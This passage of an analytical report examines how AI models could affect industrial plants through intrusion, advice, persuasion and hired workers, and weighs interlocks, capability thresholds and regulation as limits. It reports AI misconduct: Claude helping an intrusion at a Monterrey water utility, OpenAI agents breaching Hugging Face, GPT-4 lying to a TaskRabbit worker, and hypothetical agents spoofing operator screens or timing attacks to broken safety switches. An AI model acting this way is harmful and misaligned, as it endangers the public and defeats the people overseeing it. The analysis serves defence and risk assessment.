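The shortage of expertise protected plants, though nobody designed it as a safeguard. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 groups can break into a utility's office network, one in 100 of them understands industrial equipment, and the plant's remaining defences stop nine attempts in ten. If the 10 groups that understand the equipment each try once, one attempt succeeds. If a model gives all 1,000 groups the same knowledge and each tries once, 100 attempts succeed, even though the plant's defences have not changed.

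This calculation exaggerates the change if a model supplies only part of the expertise. In Monterrey, a model applied general knowledge of industrial systems without prompting, but an attacker still needs knowledge of the site. Models may make that easier to collect too, because much of the work is reading documents, logs and configuration files for hours, and AI, as Thomas points out, doesn't need to stop to eat. Paul Shaver of the security company Armadin told Axios that agents can already explore networks and analyse large amounts of data without necessarily setting off alerts.

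Defenders can use the same expertise. Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, an American government laboratory, worked with Anthropic and used Claude to imitate attacks on a detailed simulation of a water treatment plant. This took far less time than a human expert would have needed, which could let a utility test its defences more often. Fixing the problems it finds is harder. Sabin notes that many operators are short of staff and money, and that testing or upgrading their systems can interrupt services people rely on.

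### The gap between laboratory and field

Dragos concludes that attackers have not been using AI to compromise and disrupt industrial systems autonomously, and that current models "do not provide novel ICS or OT-specific capabilities" (ICS stands for industrial control systems, and OT for operational technology). A few months later, Booz Allen's models moved a robot arm, which conflicts less with Dragos's conclusions than it may seem to.

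An assessment of attacks from last winter is a poor guide to current models, partly because models have improved since then. When the Monterrey intrusion took place, the best run on AISI's industrial range had completed three of seven steps. Dragos had published its findings by mid-May, around the time that AISI first reported a model completing all seven. In February, AISI estimated that the length of cybersecurity task a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months. At that rate, it would more than triple between February and October, and two models released in the spring did better than the trend. The estimate was for general cybersecurity tasks, so it gives only a rough idea of how fast industrial skills improved.

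Dragos's claim also covers only novel industrial capability. A model that uses only well-known methods adds none, but it can still give an intruder an ability he lacked. Dragos itself says that AI makes industrial systems more visible to intruders already in the office network and reduces the knowledge they need.

The evidence is much better for some parts of the route than for others:

| Part of the route | Test results | Real incidents |
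|---|---|---|
| Through an office network | Two OpenAI models solved Zero Energy in every completed run | Claude did much of the technical work in Monterrey; OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face |
| Into the control network | Booz Allen's models got there in just over 16 minutes | Claude's login attempts failed in Monterrey |
| Moving equipment | Booz Allen's models moved a robot arm | The Monterrey intruder did not get this far |

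The office-network results are hard to dismiss as a product of easy tests, because the attack on Hugging Face was against a real company's system. Tests of the rest of the route leave out a good deal. AISI's ranges had no defenders, and a laboratory may be tidier than a plant where equipment has accumulated over 30 years and some valves still turn only by hand. These differences could make a real plant harder to control, though old equipment that reacts badly to unexpected commands may be easier to disrupt.

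Records of real attacks have the opposite bias. They understate what attackers can do, because they leave out undiscovered intrusions and depend partly on what attackers wanted to do. Most thieves have no reason to stop a pump, so the fact that few have used AI to do so is only weak evidence that they couldn't.

Nearly everyone reporting on this subject has a commercial interest in it. Booz Allen sells Vellox, a suite of AI security products, and its August report urges the United States to speed up AI for both attack and defence. Frenos, Dragos and Kaspersky are also security companies, and they all benefit if plant owners are worried. Dragos has some credibility because it plays down the more dramatic claims, but it also tells owners that prevention alone is no longer enough and that they need to monitor their industrial networks, which is part of its business. AISI, a government body with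 no product to sell, reported a more modest industrial result of three successes in ten attempts.

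## People as the route from text to physical effect

A model with no tools can affect equipment only through people. It needs a reader who has access to the physical system, some reason to act on the text and the ability to do what it describes. A water company's operators, for example, can get past the kind of login that stopped Claude in Monterrey.

A person reading a model's output can supply much of what the model lacks. A homeowner who asks a chatbot why her boiler has lost pressure can read the gauge, turn the valve, report what happened and ask again. The model only has to predict well enough to suggest a sensible next step, which it can do without knowing what it is or whether the boiler is real.

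People turn a model's output into physical effects by following advice they asked for, by doing something the model persuaded them to do, or by doing a job for pay. Someone who asks for advice already wants the result, so the model mainly has to be right. To persuade someone, the model has to create or strengthen a motive. A hired person is motivated by the pay, but somebody has to provide the money.

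### Following advice

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether advice from a model lets people do practical work they otherwise couldn't. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience to work alone on standard biology tasks, for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 77 to use the leading models of mid-2025 and the internet, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants the methods or told them which materials to use. Staff judged the results without knowing which group each sample came from.

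The main outcome was completing three core tasks. Four people with models did so (5.2 per cent), compared with five without (6.6 per cent). The risk ratio was 0.79 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the models might have cut the chance of finishing to about a quarter or raised it to more than two and a half times what it was without them. Hong and colleagues had expected far more people to finish, and with so few they had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

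The models seem to have helped with parts of the work. The group with models had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. In an analysis that pooled all five tasks in the trial, the researchers estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing the results.

Computer-based tests had suggested a much larger effect. According to METR (2026), OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to models raised novices' accuracy from about 5 per cent to over 17 per cent.

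A laboratory trial measures physical influence better than a question-answering test. The novice has to notice that something has gone wrong, describe it, recognise a bad answer and then do the work by hand, all of which a question-answering test leaves out. A trial also has a control group with only the internet, which shows roughly what would have happened without the model. A model could answer every question correctly and still add nothing to what a novice would have learned from a video. Both groups in the trial rated YouTube as their most helpful resource.

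That preference fits the view that skill is often a bigger barrier than knowledge for untrained people, which appears in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a pilot study at Los Alamos National Laboratory. Professional scientists may face a similar limit. Hall reports in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* that researchers use AI heavily but get less help from it in the laboratory.

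Lack of skill was only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (November 2026), Rodriguez, Mak and Admans reported from the participants' chat records that the models had often given wrong advice, even on a step that involved no laboratory work. They found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better, so a repeat of the trial today could well show a larger benefit.

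The effect of a text also depends on who reads it. In *Toward Human-in-the-Loop Robot Failure Recovery* (2026), people had to act on 24 requests for help that language models had written. Experts succeeded in 73.9 per cent of 280 trials and novices in 57.5 per cent of another 280. An expert can fill in what the request leaves out, much as a boiler's controller works out how to reach a set point.

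### Changing an opinion and changing an action

Language models can persuade people to do things they had not planned to do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, involving 14,779 people, in which models talked to British adults for about seven minutes and tried to get them to sign a real petition with their name and email address. People who had the persuasive conversation were 12.8 percentage points more likely to sign in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second, than people who had chatted to a model about something neutral.

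Changes in opinion were a poor guide to these changes in behaviour. Across the 15 versions of the conversation in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing it was only 0.05. In the second, giving people information about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but produced the smallest increase in signatures. Opinions shifted mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did. A model might therefore be able to get a valve opened by reaching an operator who already thinks it should be open but hasn't opened it yet, without having to convince a reluctant one.

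Signing a petition carries little risk, though, while an operator who opens a valve against orders could lose his job. Hackenburg and colleagues did not test any action that risky. They also paid people to take part in the conversation, and in ordinary use people may have no such incentive to talk to a model.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday use. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against the user's view of universal basic income, but only when the subject fitted the conversation. This shifted opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for a single openly persuasive conversation that another group had at the end. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the equivalent shifts were about 1 and 21 percentage points.

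The covert chatbot raised the subject in only about 3.4 per cent of conversations, and 40 per cent of its users never encountered it. Even for people who received the arguments, Velez and colleagues estimate an effect of only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is much less persuasive than a sustained discussion. The study measured only opinions, which were loosely related to signatures in the petition experiments, so its results don't show how many people a covert chatbot could persuade to act.

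*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) found that between 36 and 42 per cent of a conversation's persuasive effect remained a month later. That much fading matters in an election campaign, but it matters much less if someone only has to stay persuaded long enough to take a single action in a control room.

### Hiring somebody

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023) describes the best-known case of a model recruiting a person. During a test by the Alignment Research Center, a safety organisation, GPT-4 got a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for odd jobs, to solve a CAPTCHA for it. CAPTCHAs are puzzles meant to keep out automated programs, and the worker asked GPT-4 whether it was a robot. GPT-4 had been prompted to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment.

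A researcher suggested TaskRabbit and, because GPT-4 had no browser, carried out the model's actions on the website. GPT-4 came up with the excuse it gave the worker, though people often retell the story as if it had come up with the whole plan. The job took place entirely on a screen, so the episode is better evidence that a model could deceive a worker than that it could get an object moved.

By 2026, agents could hire people for physical jobs without a researcher in between. RentAHuman is a marketplace where software can directly find, book and pay workers. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) found 303 live tasks there on 20 February, when the site advertised 539,000 registered workers. By December, the site advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

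Agents posted few of the jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) audited 779 tasks from a snapshot taken on 31 May, all but one from RentAHuman. Nearly half (48.5 per cent) asked for physical action. Accounts labelled as agents or bots had posted 72 of the 779 tasks, under only 20 names, and accounts labelled as human had posted 676. The labels are unverified. More than half of the tasks had already been cancelled, so the counts measure what requesters advertised rather than what workers did.

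Many listings also asked for evidence that the job was done, including a photograph in 37.1 per cent of cases. The photograph gives an agent feedback, and a hired person can also report a problem that the agent didn't ask about, such as a broken lock.

Andon Labs, an AI company, has gone further and let agents recruit permanent staff. One agent advertised for a café barista, screened the applicants, interviewed them by phone and made offers (Fortune, 2026). At the company's shop in San Francisco, an agent called Luna hired two full-time workers. They greet customers and restock the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026). KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that Luna has had trouble scheduling them and has placed large unnecessary orders. Those orders are a small example of an agent affecting the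 physical world by mistake, since someone has to store the goods.

The shop also shows how much a model needs from people before it can hire anyone. Its owners gave Luna $100,000 and a three-year lease, and Andon Labs is the workers' legal employer. A model limited to chat can't pay workers, so it would first have to persuade someone to hire them.

### Systems that only answer questions

Researchers discussed AI systems without tools well before chatbots were common. In *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012), Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom considered an "Oracle AI", which acts on the world only by answering questions. The proposal was attractive because such a system has no robots or network connections to misuse. They concluded that it might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

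People ask questions in order to act on the answers. If engineers ask an oracle, an AI that only answers questions, how to strengthen a dam and then build what it recommends, its answer has led them to move thousands of tonnes of concrete. An oracle with goals of its own could choose its answers for their effect on the reader. Even without such goals, it could give an answer that meets the request as worded but has a consequence nobody thought to rule out, such as a stronger dam that floods a village upstream.

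Removing a model's tools doesn't remove its influence, but how much remains depends on how good its answers are and how closely people follow them. The novices in the laboratory could ask a model questions for eight weeks, and most still couldn't finish the work.

### Forecasts that change what they forecast

An answer can change the world even if it contains no advice. Suppose a model forecasts what percentage of a town's drivers will fill their tanks tomorrow, and the local paper prints the figure. With no forecast, 10 per cent would fill up. But some drivers who read the forecast worry that the pumps will run dry, so the actual percentage is

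*y* = 10 + 0.5*f*,

where *f* is the forecast. A forecast of 10 brings out 15 per cent of drivers. If the developer retrains the model on that result, it forecasts 15 and 17.5 per cent turn up. The forecasts eventually settle at 20, where forecast and result agree. The model is now perfectly accurate, and twice as many drivers are filling up as would have done without it. If a filling station runs dry, the influence is material.

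Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) analysed this effect in *Performative Prediction*. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best predictor of the data that its own use produces. They proved that repeated retraining leads to a stable model if

ε < γ/β,

where ε measures how strongly the data respond to a change in the model, and γ and β describe how the penalty for errors curves and how quickly it changes. With the usual squared-error penalty, γ/β is 1 in the petrol example, and ε is the 0.5 in the equation. If it were 1.2 instead, each forecast would provoke an even bigger rush until every driver was in the queue. The response can also be negative, as when a forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers elsewhere and leaves the road clear.

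To have an effect, the forecaster in this example only needs readers who believe it. It has no aim, tools or situational awareness, and it doesn't need to predict its own effect because retraining reaches the stable forecast by trial and error.

If drivers ignore low forecasts but panic at high ones, a forecast of a calm day and a forecast of a rush could both come true, and training for accuracy gives the model no reason to prefer the calm day. *Good and Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rorke, 2017) proposes scoring the system only when a random process has erased its answer before anyone could read it. In the petrol example, the best forecast would then be 10 per cent. Causing a rush would not improve the system's score, but its forecast will be wrong whenever people do read it.

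### Whether the person in between is a safeguard

However, a person, unlike a valve, can question an instruction and refuse it. An experienced plumber will reject advice to seal a boiler's flue, and a hired courier may wonder why a stranger wants a parcel left beside a substation.

People are best at checking what a model tells them when they know the subject, have time to think and can see what the action will do. The novices in the trial did not know the subject, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. The people who rely most on a model's advice are therefore often the least able to check it. A hired worker may know the trade well but see only one part of the job. For example, an agent could pay one person to collect a key, another to deliver it and a third to open a door, and each request would look ordinary.

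A person can also make the check and still be misled. The TaskRabbit worker asked whether the client was a robot and accepted a false answer. When users rated how much their chatbot was trying to persuade them, those with the covertly persuasive one gave ratings only 0.13 standard deviations higher than other users did.

Under pressure, people may not check at all. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette, Li and colleagues staged a fire alarm and had a robot guide people out of a building. All 26 participants followed it, although half had watched the same robot navigate badly a few minutes earlier. The robot didn't use a language model, but an operator consulting a chatbot while alarms sound is in a similar position. In the Claude Code approval tests, most testers let a dangerous command through, which suggests that routine can keep people from checking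 much as panic does.

Scale changes the odds as well. Suppose a person refuses a harmful request 99 times in 100. If the request goes to *N* people who decide independently, the chance that at least one of them complies is

1 − 0.99ᴺ.

If each person independently has a 1 per cent chance of complying with a request, the chance that at least one complies is 63 per cent for 100 people and more than 99.99 per cent for 1,000. A careful operator is therefore a good safeguard for one plant, but most people being careful does little to stop a request that only one of them has to accept. A plan is less likely to work when more people must all agree to it. If five people must comply, each with the same 1 per cent chance, the plan works once in ten billion attempts. An agent avoids this problem if it can replace anyone who refuses, which is easy in a marketplace with hundreds of thousands of workers.

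Ordinary mistakes also add up. Bengio and colleagues report that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems each week. As a hypothetical example, if one in 1,000 of them asks about a risky physical job, one answer in 1,000 is dangerously wrong, and readers catch nine in ten of those errors, then 70 people a week act on dangerous advice. A popular model can also give the same wrong answer to everyone who asks, whereas human advisers make different mistakes.

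Contacting many people makes a problem easier to discover. If 1,000 people receive the same strange request and 990 refuse, any of the 990 can report it, and the company that runs the model or the marketplace can step in. That helps only if the reports arrive before the ten who agreed finish the job.

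## How knowledge, prediction and access combine into a threshold

No test of a model alone can give a plant owner a score above which the model is too dangerous to connect to equipment, because its physical effects also depend on the access and knowledge that others supply. Gemini needed very little knowledge to switch on a boiler, because a homeowner had connected the boiler and a stranger had written the instructions. In Monterrey, Claude recognised an industrial gateway without help but had no known effect on the water supply, because it had no working login. Ranking these two cases by the model's knowledge would put them in the wrong order. Access alone is no better as a measure, since GPT-6 Astra had full control of two simulated arms but built the tower in only 2 per cent of trials.

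### Sufficient combinations

A *sufficient combination* for an effect is a set of conditions that together make the effect possible, with none to spare. Most effects have several such combinations:

- To disturb a process, it can be enough to have a live connection, a command that the equipment accepts and no working safety device in the way.
- To steer a slow process, an agent can manage with a live connection, accurate readings and a rough idea of which way each control moves the result.
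- A model without tools needs a person who has access and is willing to act, and advice good enough to work.
- An intruder's agent needs a network path to the equipment, the skill to break in and enough time before anyone notices.

Let *M* be the set of conditions that the model meets by itself and *D* the set that the deployment supplies, including its people and equipment. An effect is possible if, for at least one sufficient combination *S*,

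*S* ⊆ *M* ∪ *D*.

The physical effect is the same whether *M* or *D* supplies a condition. A model that meets hardly any of the conditions can therefore be dangerous if its deployment supplies the rest. If even one condition is missing, a model can be harmless despite meeting nearly all of them.

The formula covers what a system could do, which may be more than it actually does. Extra knowledge can make harm less likely, because a model that recognises a danger might refuse to continue.

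### What can replace what

Facts in the prompt can replace situational awareness as long as they stay accurate. They go out of date when people react to what the agent does, because a prompt written on Monday can't include an alarm that an engineer adds on Tuesday. The facts also don't help if the model doesn't use them, as happened in Mythos 5's attack on a real person.

CISA and its partner agencies advise owners to protect network diagrams, equipment lists and control logic in particular, because documents can supply so much site knowledge. A piping diagram may stay correct for 20 years, far longer than a pressure reading.

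Feedback can replace prediction only where the agent survives its mistakes and can learn from them. If its first error bursts a pipe, the reading that reveals the error comes too late to prevent the damage. Feedback also can't teach an agent about a rare dangerous state that it has never encountered.

Skill can replace granted access. An agent that can find flaws in software may not need the owner to give it a password, as the OpenAI agents showed when they broke into Hugging Face. Skill can't overcome physical separation, though. To turn a valve that has only a handwheel, or send a command where there is no cable, an agent would need a person to turn the wheel or lay the cable, however good it is at breaking into computers.

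### A pumping station under five deployments

Suppose a pump fills a 5-metre-deep tank on a hill above a village. A sensor sends the water level to a local controller, which starts the pump when the level falls to 2 metres and stops it at 4 metres. A float switch at 4.7 metres is wired into the pump's power circuit. If the water lifts the float, the circuit opens and the pump stops. This hardwired interlock works without a computer, so no message on the network can override it.

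Suppose a model recommends stopping the pump at 5.5 metres, which would suit a larger tank shown on an old drawing. If the controller receives that value, it will never stop the pump, because the water can't get that high. The float switch should then stop the pump. If the switch fails, water runs over the rim towards the houses below.

The same model could make this mistake in any of five deployments.

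| Deployment | What the model must supply | What the deployment supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Chat only | General knowledge of pumps and tanks, and advice that an operator finds plausible | An operator who describes the station, judges the answer and changes the setting |
| Reading sensors | The ability to interpret readings and estimate demand | Live levels, and an operator who makes any change |
| Proposing set points for approval | A value for a setting | The setting's name and units, and an operator who approves or rejects the value |
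| Writing set points | A value for a setting | The name and units, a live connection and a controller that runs the pump |
| Command line on the plant network | The ability to find the controller, understand its program and predict the effect of a change | A network path, and any documents or passwords stored on the computer |

In chat, the operator has to look up the current setting before changing it and may notice that 5.5 metres is higher than the tank. Sensor readings make the model's advice more accurate and give a reason to trust it more, but they may not show how high the tank's rim is.

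The approval step is useful only if the operator checks the value. Operators with the same habits as the testers in Anthropic's study of permission requests would approve most bad set points. CISA and its partners suggest putting an AI system's recommendations through the plant's existing process for reviewing changes. An engineer who compares the proposal with a current drawing would probably catch this bad set point.

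They urge more caution with systems that act directly, because a problem can escalate before operators notice it. If the water rises 1 metre an hour, it takes an hour to get from the normal stopping point to the rim, which is enough time for an operator watching the screen but not for one who checks it twice a day.

Causing the same overflow is harder from the command line than with the set-point tool, because the agent has to find the right controller among many and work out how to change it. But the agent may also be able to do things that the set-point tool doesn't allow, such as rewriting the controller's program or making the operator's screen show a normal level while the tank fills. It still can't reach the float switch. If the station's only cut-off were a few lines of code in the same controller, the agent could disable it with the access it used to change the stopping level.

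### What an interlock covers

An interlock protects against one dangerous condition. If an agent with write access sets both levels far too low, the pump stays off while the village empties the tank. The float switch is at the top of the tank, so it can't detect that the water is low. The owner would need a separate low-level alarm or a second source of water.

Interlocks also fail, and a cut-off that engineers rarely need can stay broken for months without anyone noticing. Suppose a switch fails on average once in ten years and an engineer tests it once a year. A failure is equally likely at any point in the year, so it lasts six months on average before the test reveals it. If λ is the failure rate and *T* the time between tests, the chance that the switch is out of order when the water reaches it is about

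λ*T*/2 = 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.05.

With monthly tests, the figure falls to about 0.004, so an owner can cut the danger from a connected model to about a twelfth without learning anything about it.

### Invented probabilities for two deployments

The figures in the next table are invented to show how much a deployment can change the risk. They assume the recommendation is wrong. A wrong recommendation "fits the site" if it names a setting that this station has and gives a value that would overfill this tank. Many wrong answers in chat would not fit, for example because they name a setting on another make of controller. A set-point tool supplies the right name and units, so a wrong answer is more likely to be a valid command.

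| Invented probability | Chat only | Writing set points |
|---|---|---|
| The wrong recommendation fits the site | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| It reaches the controller | 0.1 (the operator follows it) | 1 (nobody has to approve it) |
| The cut-off fails | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| **Overflow** | **0.001** | **0.045** |
| Overflow if there is no cut-off | 0.02 | 0.9 |

Giving the same model write access makes a wrong recommendation 45 times as likely to cause an overflow. Removing the cut-off multiplies the risk by another 20, so the same mistake is 900 times as likely to cause one in the worst of these four cases as in the best.

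The overall risk also depends on how often the model is wrong. Live readings should make it wrong less often, but even if it made no more recommendations than before, its error rate would have to fall to one forty-fifth of its level in chat to cancel the effect of write access. It would probably make more. An operator may consult a chatbot once a month, whereas an agent that adjusts the level every 15 minutes makes nearly 3,000 decisions a month.

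### When the probabilities cannot be multiplied

The calculation is correct only if each probability takes the earlier events into account. Let *F* mean that the recommendation fits the site, *R* that it reaches the controller, and *C* that the cut-off fails. Then

*P*(overflow) = *P*(*F*) × *P*(*R* | *F*) × *P*(*C* | *F*, *R*).

The last term is the chance that the cut-off switch fails when a bad set point has arrived. Using the switch's ordinary failure rate for this term assumes that bad set points are no more common when the switch is broken than when it works.

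A shared cause breaks that assumption. Suppose severe frost comes on 1 per cent of days, and always jams the float switch. On other days the switch is out of order 4 per cent of the time, so its overall failure rate is still about 5 per cent. But frost also freezes the level sensor, and the false readings lead the agent to send bad set points. If a fifth of all its bad set points come during frost, the chance that the cut-off fails when needed is

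0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.232.

The probability of an overflow with write access is then 0.9 × 0.232, or about 0.21, which is more than four times the earlier figure. These numbers are also invented, but the error they illustrate is easy to make because the switch's test records would still show only 5 per cent.

People can also be a shared cause of failure. An operator in a hurry might accept the model's advice without checking it and, on the same day, prop up a float switch that keeps tripping.

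The cut-off switch's ordinary failure rate may hardly matter in a deliberate attack. An intruder or a scheming model that can read the maintenance log can wait until an engineer has taken the switch away for repair, when the probability that the cut-off fails is close to 1. Situational awareness makes a large difference in cases like this.

For repeated attempts, assuming independence can instead overstate the risk. If the cut-off had an independent 5 per cent chance of failing each time, the chance of at least one of 20 bad commands getting past it in an afternoon would be 64 per cent. But a cut-off that works at two o'clock will probably still work at three, so the true figure may be barely above 5 per cent.

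### Limits based on what a model can do

AI companies' safety frameworks mostly use capability thresholds, which require a company to add safeguards when a model becomes able to do something dangerous. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two levels. If a model reaches "High", OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the associated risks before deploying it. If a model reaches "Critical", OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

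In September 2026 OpenAI announced that a model had reached its Critical capability threshold for the first time. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a model that, "with the right tools and access", can find unknown security flaws and exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. So even this threshold depends on tools and access that a deployment supplies.

Anthropic includes access in one of its thresholds. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the first version of Anthropic's policy set capability levels with required safeguards for each, and that Anthropic promised to pause if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), lists "capability or usage" thresholds. One covers AI systems that are "highly relied on and have extensive access to sensitive assets" and have a moderate capacity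 for independent action and subterfuge. A model could cross that threshold without becoming more capable, if people relied on it more and gave it wider access. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, and perhaps later in governments and other high-stakes settings.

The best argument for capability thresholds is that they can protect people who never chose to use the model. At the water utility in Monterrey, an intruder brought in Claude, so no rule about how the utility connected its own AI systems would have applied. The developer can also test a model once, before thousands of owners connect it to equipment. For an open-weight model, the time before release may be the only chance to withhold it.

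But a developer can't see the pumping station, so it doesn't know whether the float switch works or whether the operator reads what he approves. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* found similar gaps in knowledge even for use inside the developer's own company. The reviewers could not tell whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, which has about 185,000 employees.

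The thresholds are also set for catastrophes rather than smaller harms such as a flooded street. It is difficult to measure whether a model has crossed one, and Anthropic acknowledges that it can't yet specify in much detail which evaluations it will use to decide. Better harnesses and models' ability to recognise tests make measurement harder.

The companies also limit deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes using sandboxes during research, running alignment tests and monitoring closely for internal use, and protecting against misuse and misalignment for external use. Such controls can add considerable overhead, which Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, put at about 20 per cent of computing for OpenAI's new monitoring.

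### Limits on how an owner connects it

Apollo Research's framework of deployment context, affordances and permissions relies instead on limits set by the system's owner. The owner can apply them without knowing exactly how capable the model is, and they protect against mistakes as well as bad intentions. Stix and colleagues argue that the limits would be necessary even if researchers solved alignment, because a well-intentioned system can still malfunction.

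Stix and colleagues warn of a "state of vulnerability", in which AI systems already have, or could obtain, enough capability, resources and access to cause a loss of control. The only part of a sufficient combination still missing is a trigger, either a mistake or a bad intention. They expect society to reach that state unless it manages AI deployment carefully, because strong economic and strategic incentives favor giving AI systems more access. Their argument is theoretical, and they don't estimate how likely any particular scenario is.

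The most detailed official advice for industrial equipment is the guidance that CISA and its partners published in December 2025. Besides limiting AI's role in safety decisions and active control, it recommends that owners:

- use one-way transfers to send data to the AI system;
- approve every new connection, and route remote access through the plant's existing protected gateways;
- test AI systems away from live equipment first, and later with real hardware attached;
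- decide in advance when to switch back to conventional automation or manual control;
- give the AI system its own identity in the logs, separate from any person or machine;
- keep staff in practice at running the plant without AI, and at checking its output against other sensors or their own senses.

At the pumping station, the first measure would let a model read the water level but not change it. The last measure would help an operator notice that a tank is filling even when the screen shows a normal level.

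The agencies also ask owners to find out what AI features their suppliers have built into their products. Some industrial devices now come with such features, which may need an internet connection. An owner who refused to connect an agent to the pump could still get one built into the next controller, so the agencies suggest negotiating the right to switch these features off.

The guidance is voluntary and leaves a lot to the owner's judgement, such as how much active control an AI system may have without a human in the loop. It also relies heavily on human oversight, which can become a formality. Thousands of owners would have to follow it, some with no engineer on site, and competition may push them to widen an agent's access. None of these measures is meant to control a model that an intruder brings, although the gateways, logs and separation would make the intruder's work harder.

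### The European Union's rules on safety components

The EU's AI Act makes some limits on deployment compulsory. It sets special requirements for "high-risk" AI systems, including for data quality and technical documentation. One high-risk category is AI used as a safety component in managing or operating critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity.

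*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July, changed the definition of a safety component and the dates. A component now qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only for convenience, automation or better performance unrelated to safety does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

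| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties begin for critical infrastructure, 16 months later than first planned |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules |
| 2 August 2030 | Deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities, including older ones |

Other systems already in use when the duties begin are exempt until their design changes significantly.

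In May 2026, before the amendment, the European Commission published draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (*Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles*, 2026). The Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives an AI pressure sensor in a drinking-water network and a system that adjusts traffic lights as examples of high-risk systems. It excludes a system that analyses traffic but doesn't directly trigger any change. It also excludes a tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline, partly because the existing safety systems keep working independently.

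That last example suggests that the agent at the pumping station might be high-risk without the float switch but not with it. If the agent's purpose is to save electricity, it counts as a safety component only if its failure would endanger people, and a working, independent cut-off makes that danger less likely. This classification is sensible, although no court has tested the reading, and the switch still wouldn't help if the tank ran empty.

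Requiring a person to approve the agent's proposals would not necessarily take it out of the high-risk category. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas, the Commission's draft classifies a system by its intended purpose, whether or not a person is involved. That seems right, since operators may approve bad proposals.

The draft has two gaps. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* points out that the infrastructure category would cover only operators that a government has designated as "critical entities". The same agent at an undesignated water company would fall outside it, even if the tank stood above as many houses. The draft also excludes a system that forecasts imbalances in an electricity grid. The Commission accepts that a faulty forecast could mislead people and affect the grid's stability, but sees no direct link between the system and the harm. People acting on a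 forecast can still cause a blackout, so this exclusion leaves out one of the main ways a model's output has physical effects.

Because the law depends on intended purpose, it must also cover owners who put a general model to a new use. Under the amended Act, a party that turns an ordinary AI system into a high-risk one can take over the provider's duties. The original provider must then disclose the system's known limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly specified that nobody should make that change. A developer can therefore avoid this duty with a sentence in its terms, which may leave a small water company to assess a model it didn't build.

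### Reassessing a system when its connections change

In the invented example, giving the pumping station's chatbot write access would make one wrong recommendation 45 times as dangerous, so any earlier assessment of the chatbot would be out of date. Sharkey and colleagues therefore propose an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances. The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case similarly recommend that a developer state in advance what observed behaviour would invalidate its safety case.

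The proposal is sound, but carrying it out could take a lot of work. Giving an agent with ten tools an eleventh creates another 1,023 combinations to check. If every new tool required a full audit, owners would probably combine several changes into one request or stop reporting the small ones, and reviewers might start approving audits as automatically as people approve permission requests.

A workable rule would reserve the full audit for the changes that matter most, such as a new path to an actuator, the removal of an approval step, or any permission that lets the agent change its own permissions. A new tool that only reads the weather forecast could go into a log for the next regular review.

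Even then, a rule based only on connections would miss some of the largest changes in risk. While the tools and permissions stay the same, the developer may replace the model, the agent's notes may grow to contain more about the site than the night staff know, or an engineer may remove the float switch for repair, which in the example makes an overflow 20 times as likely. The owner should therefore withdraw write access whenever an interlock such as the float switch is out of service, until the engineer has reinstalled and tested it.
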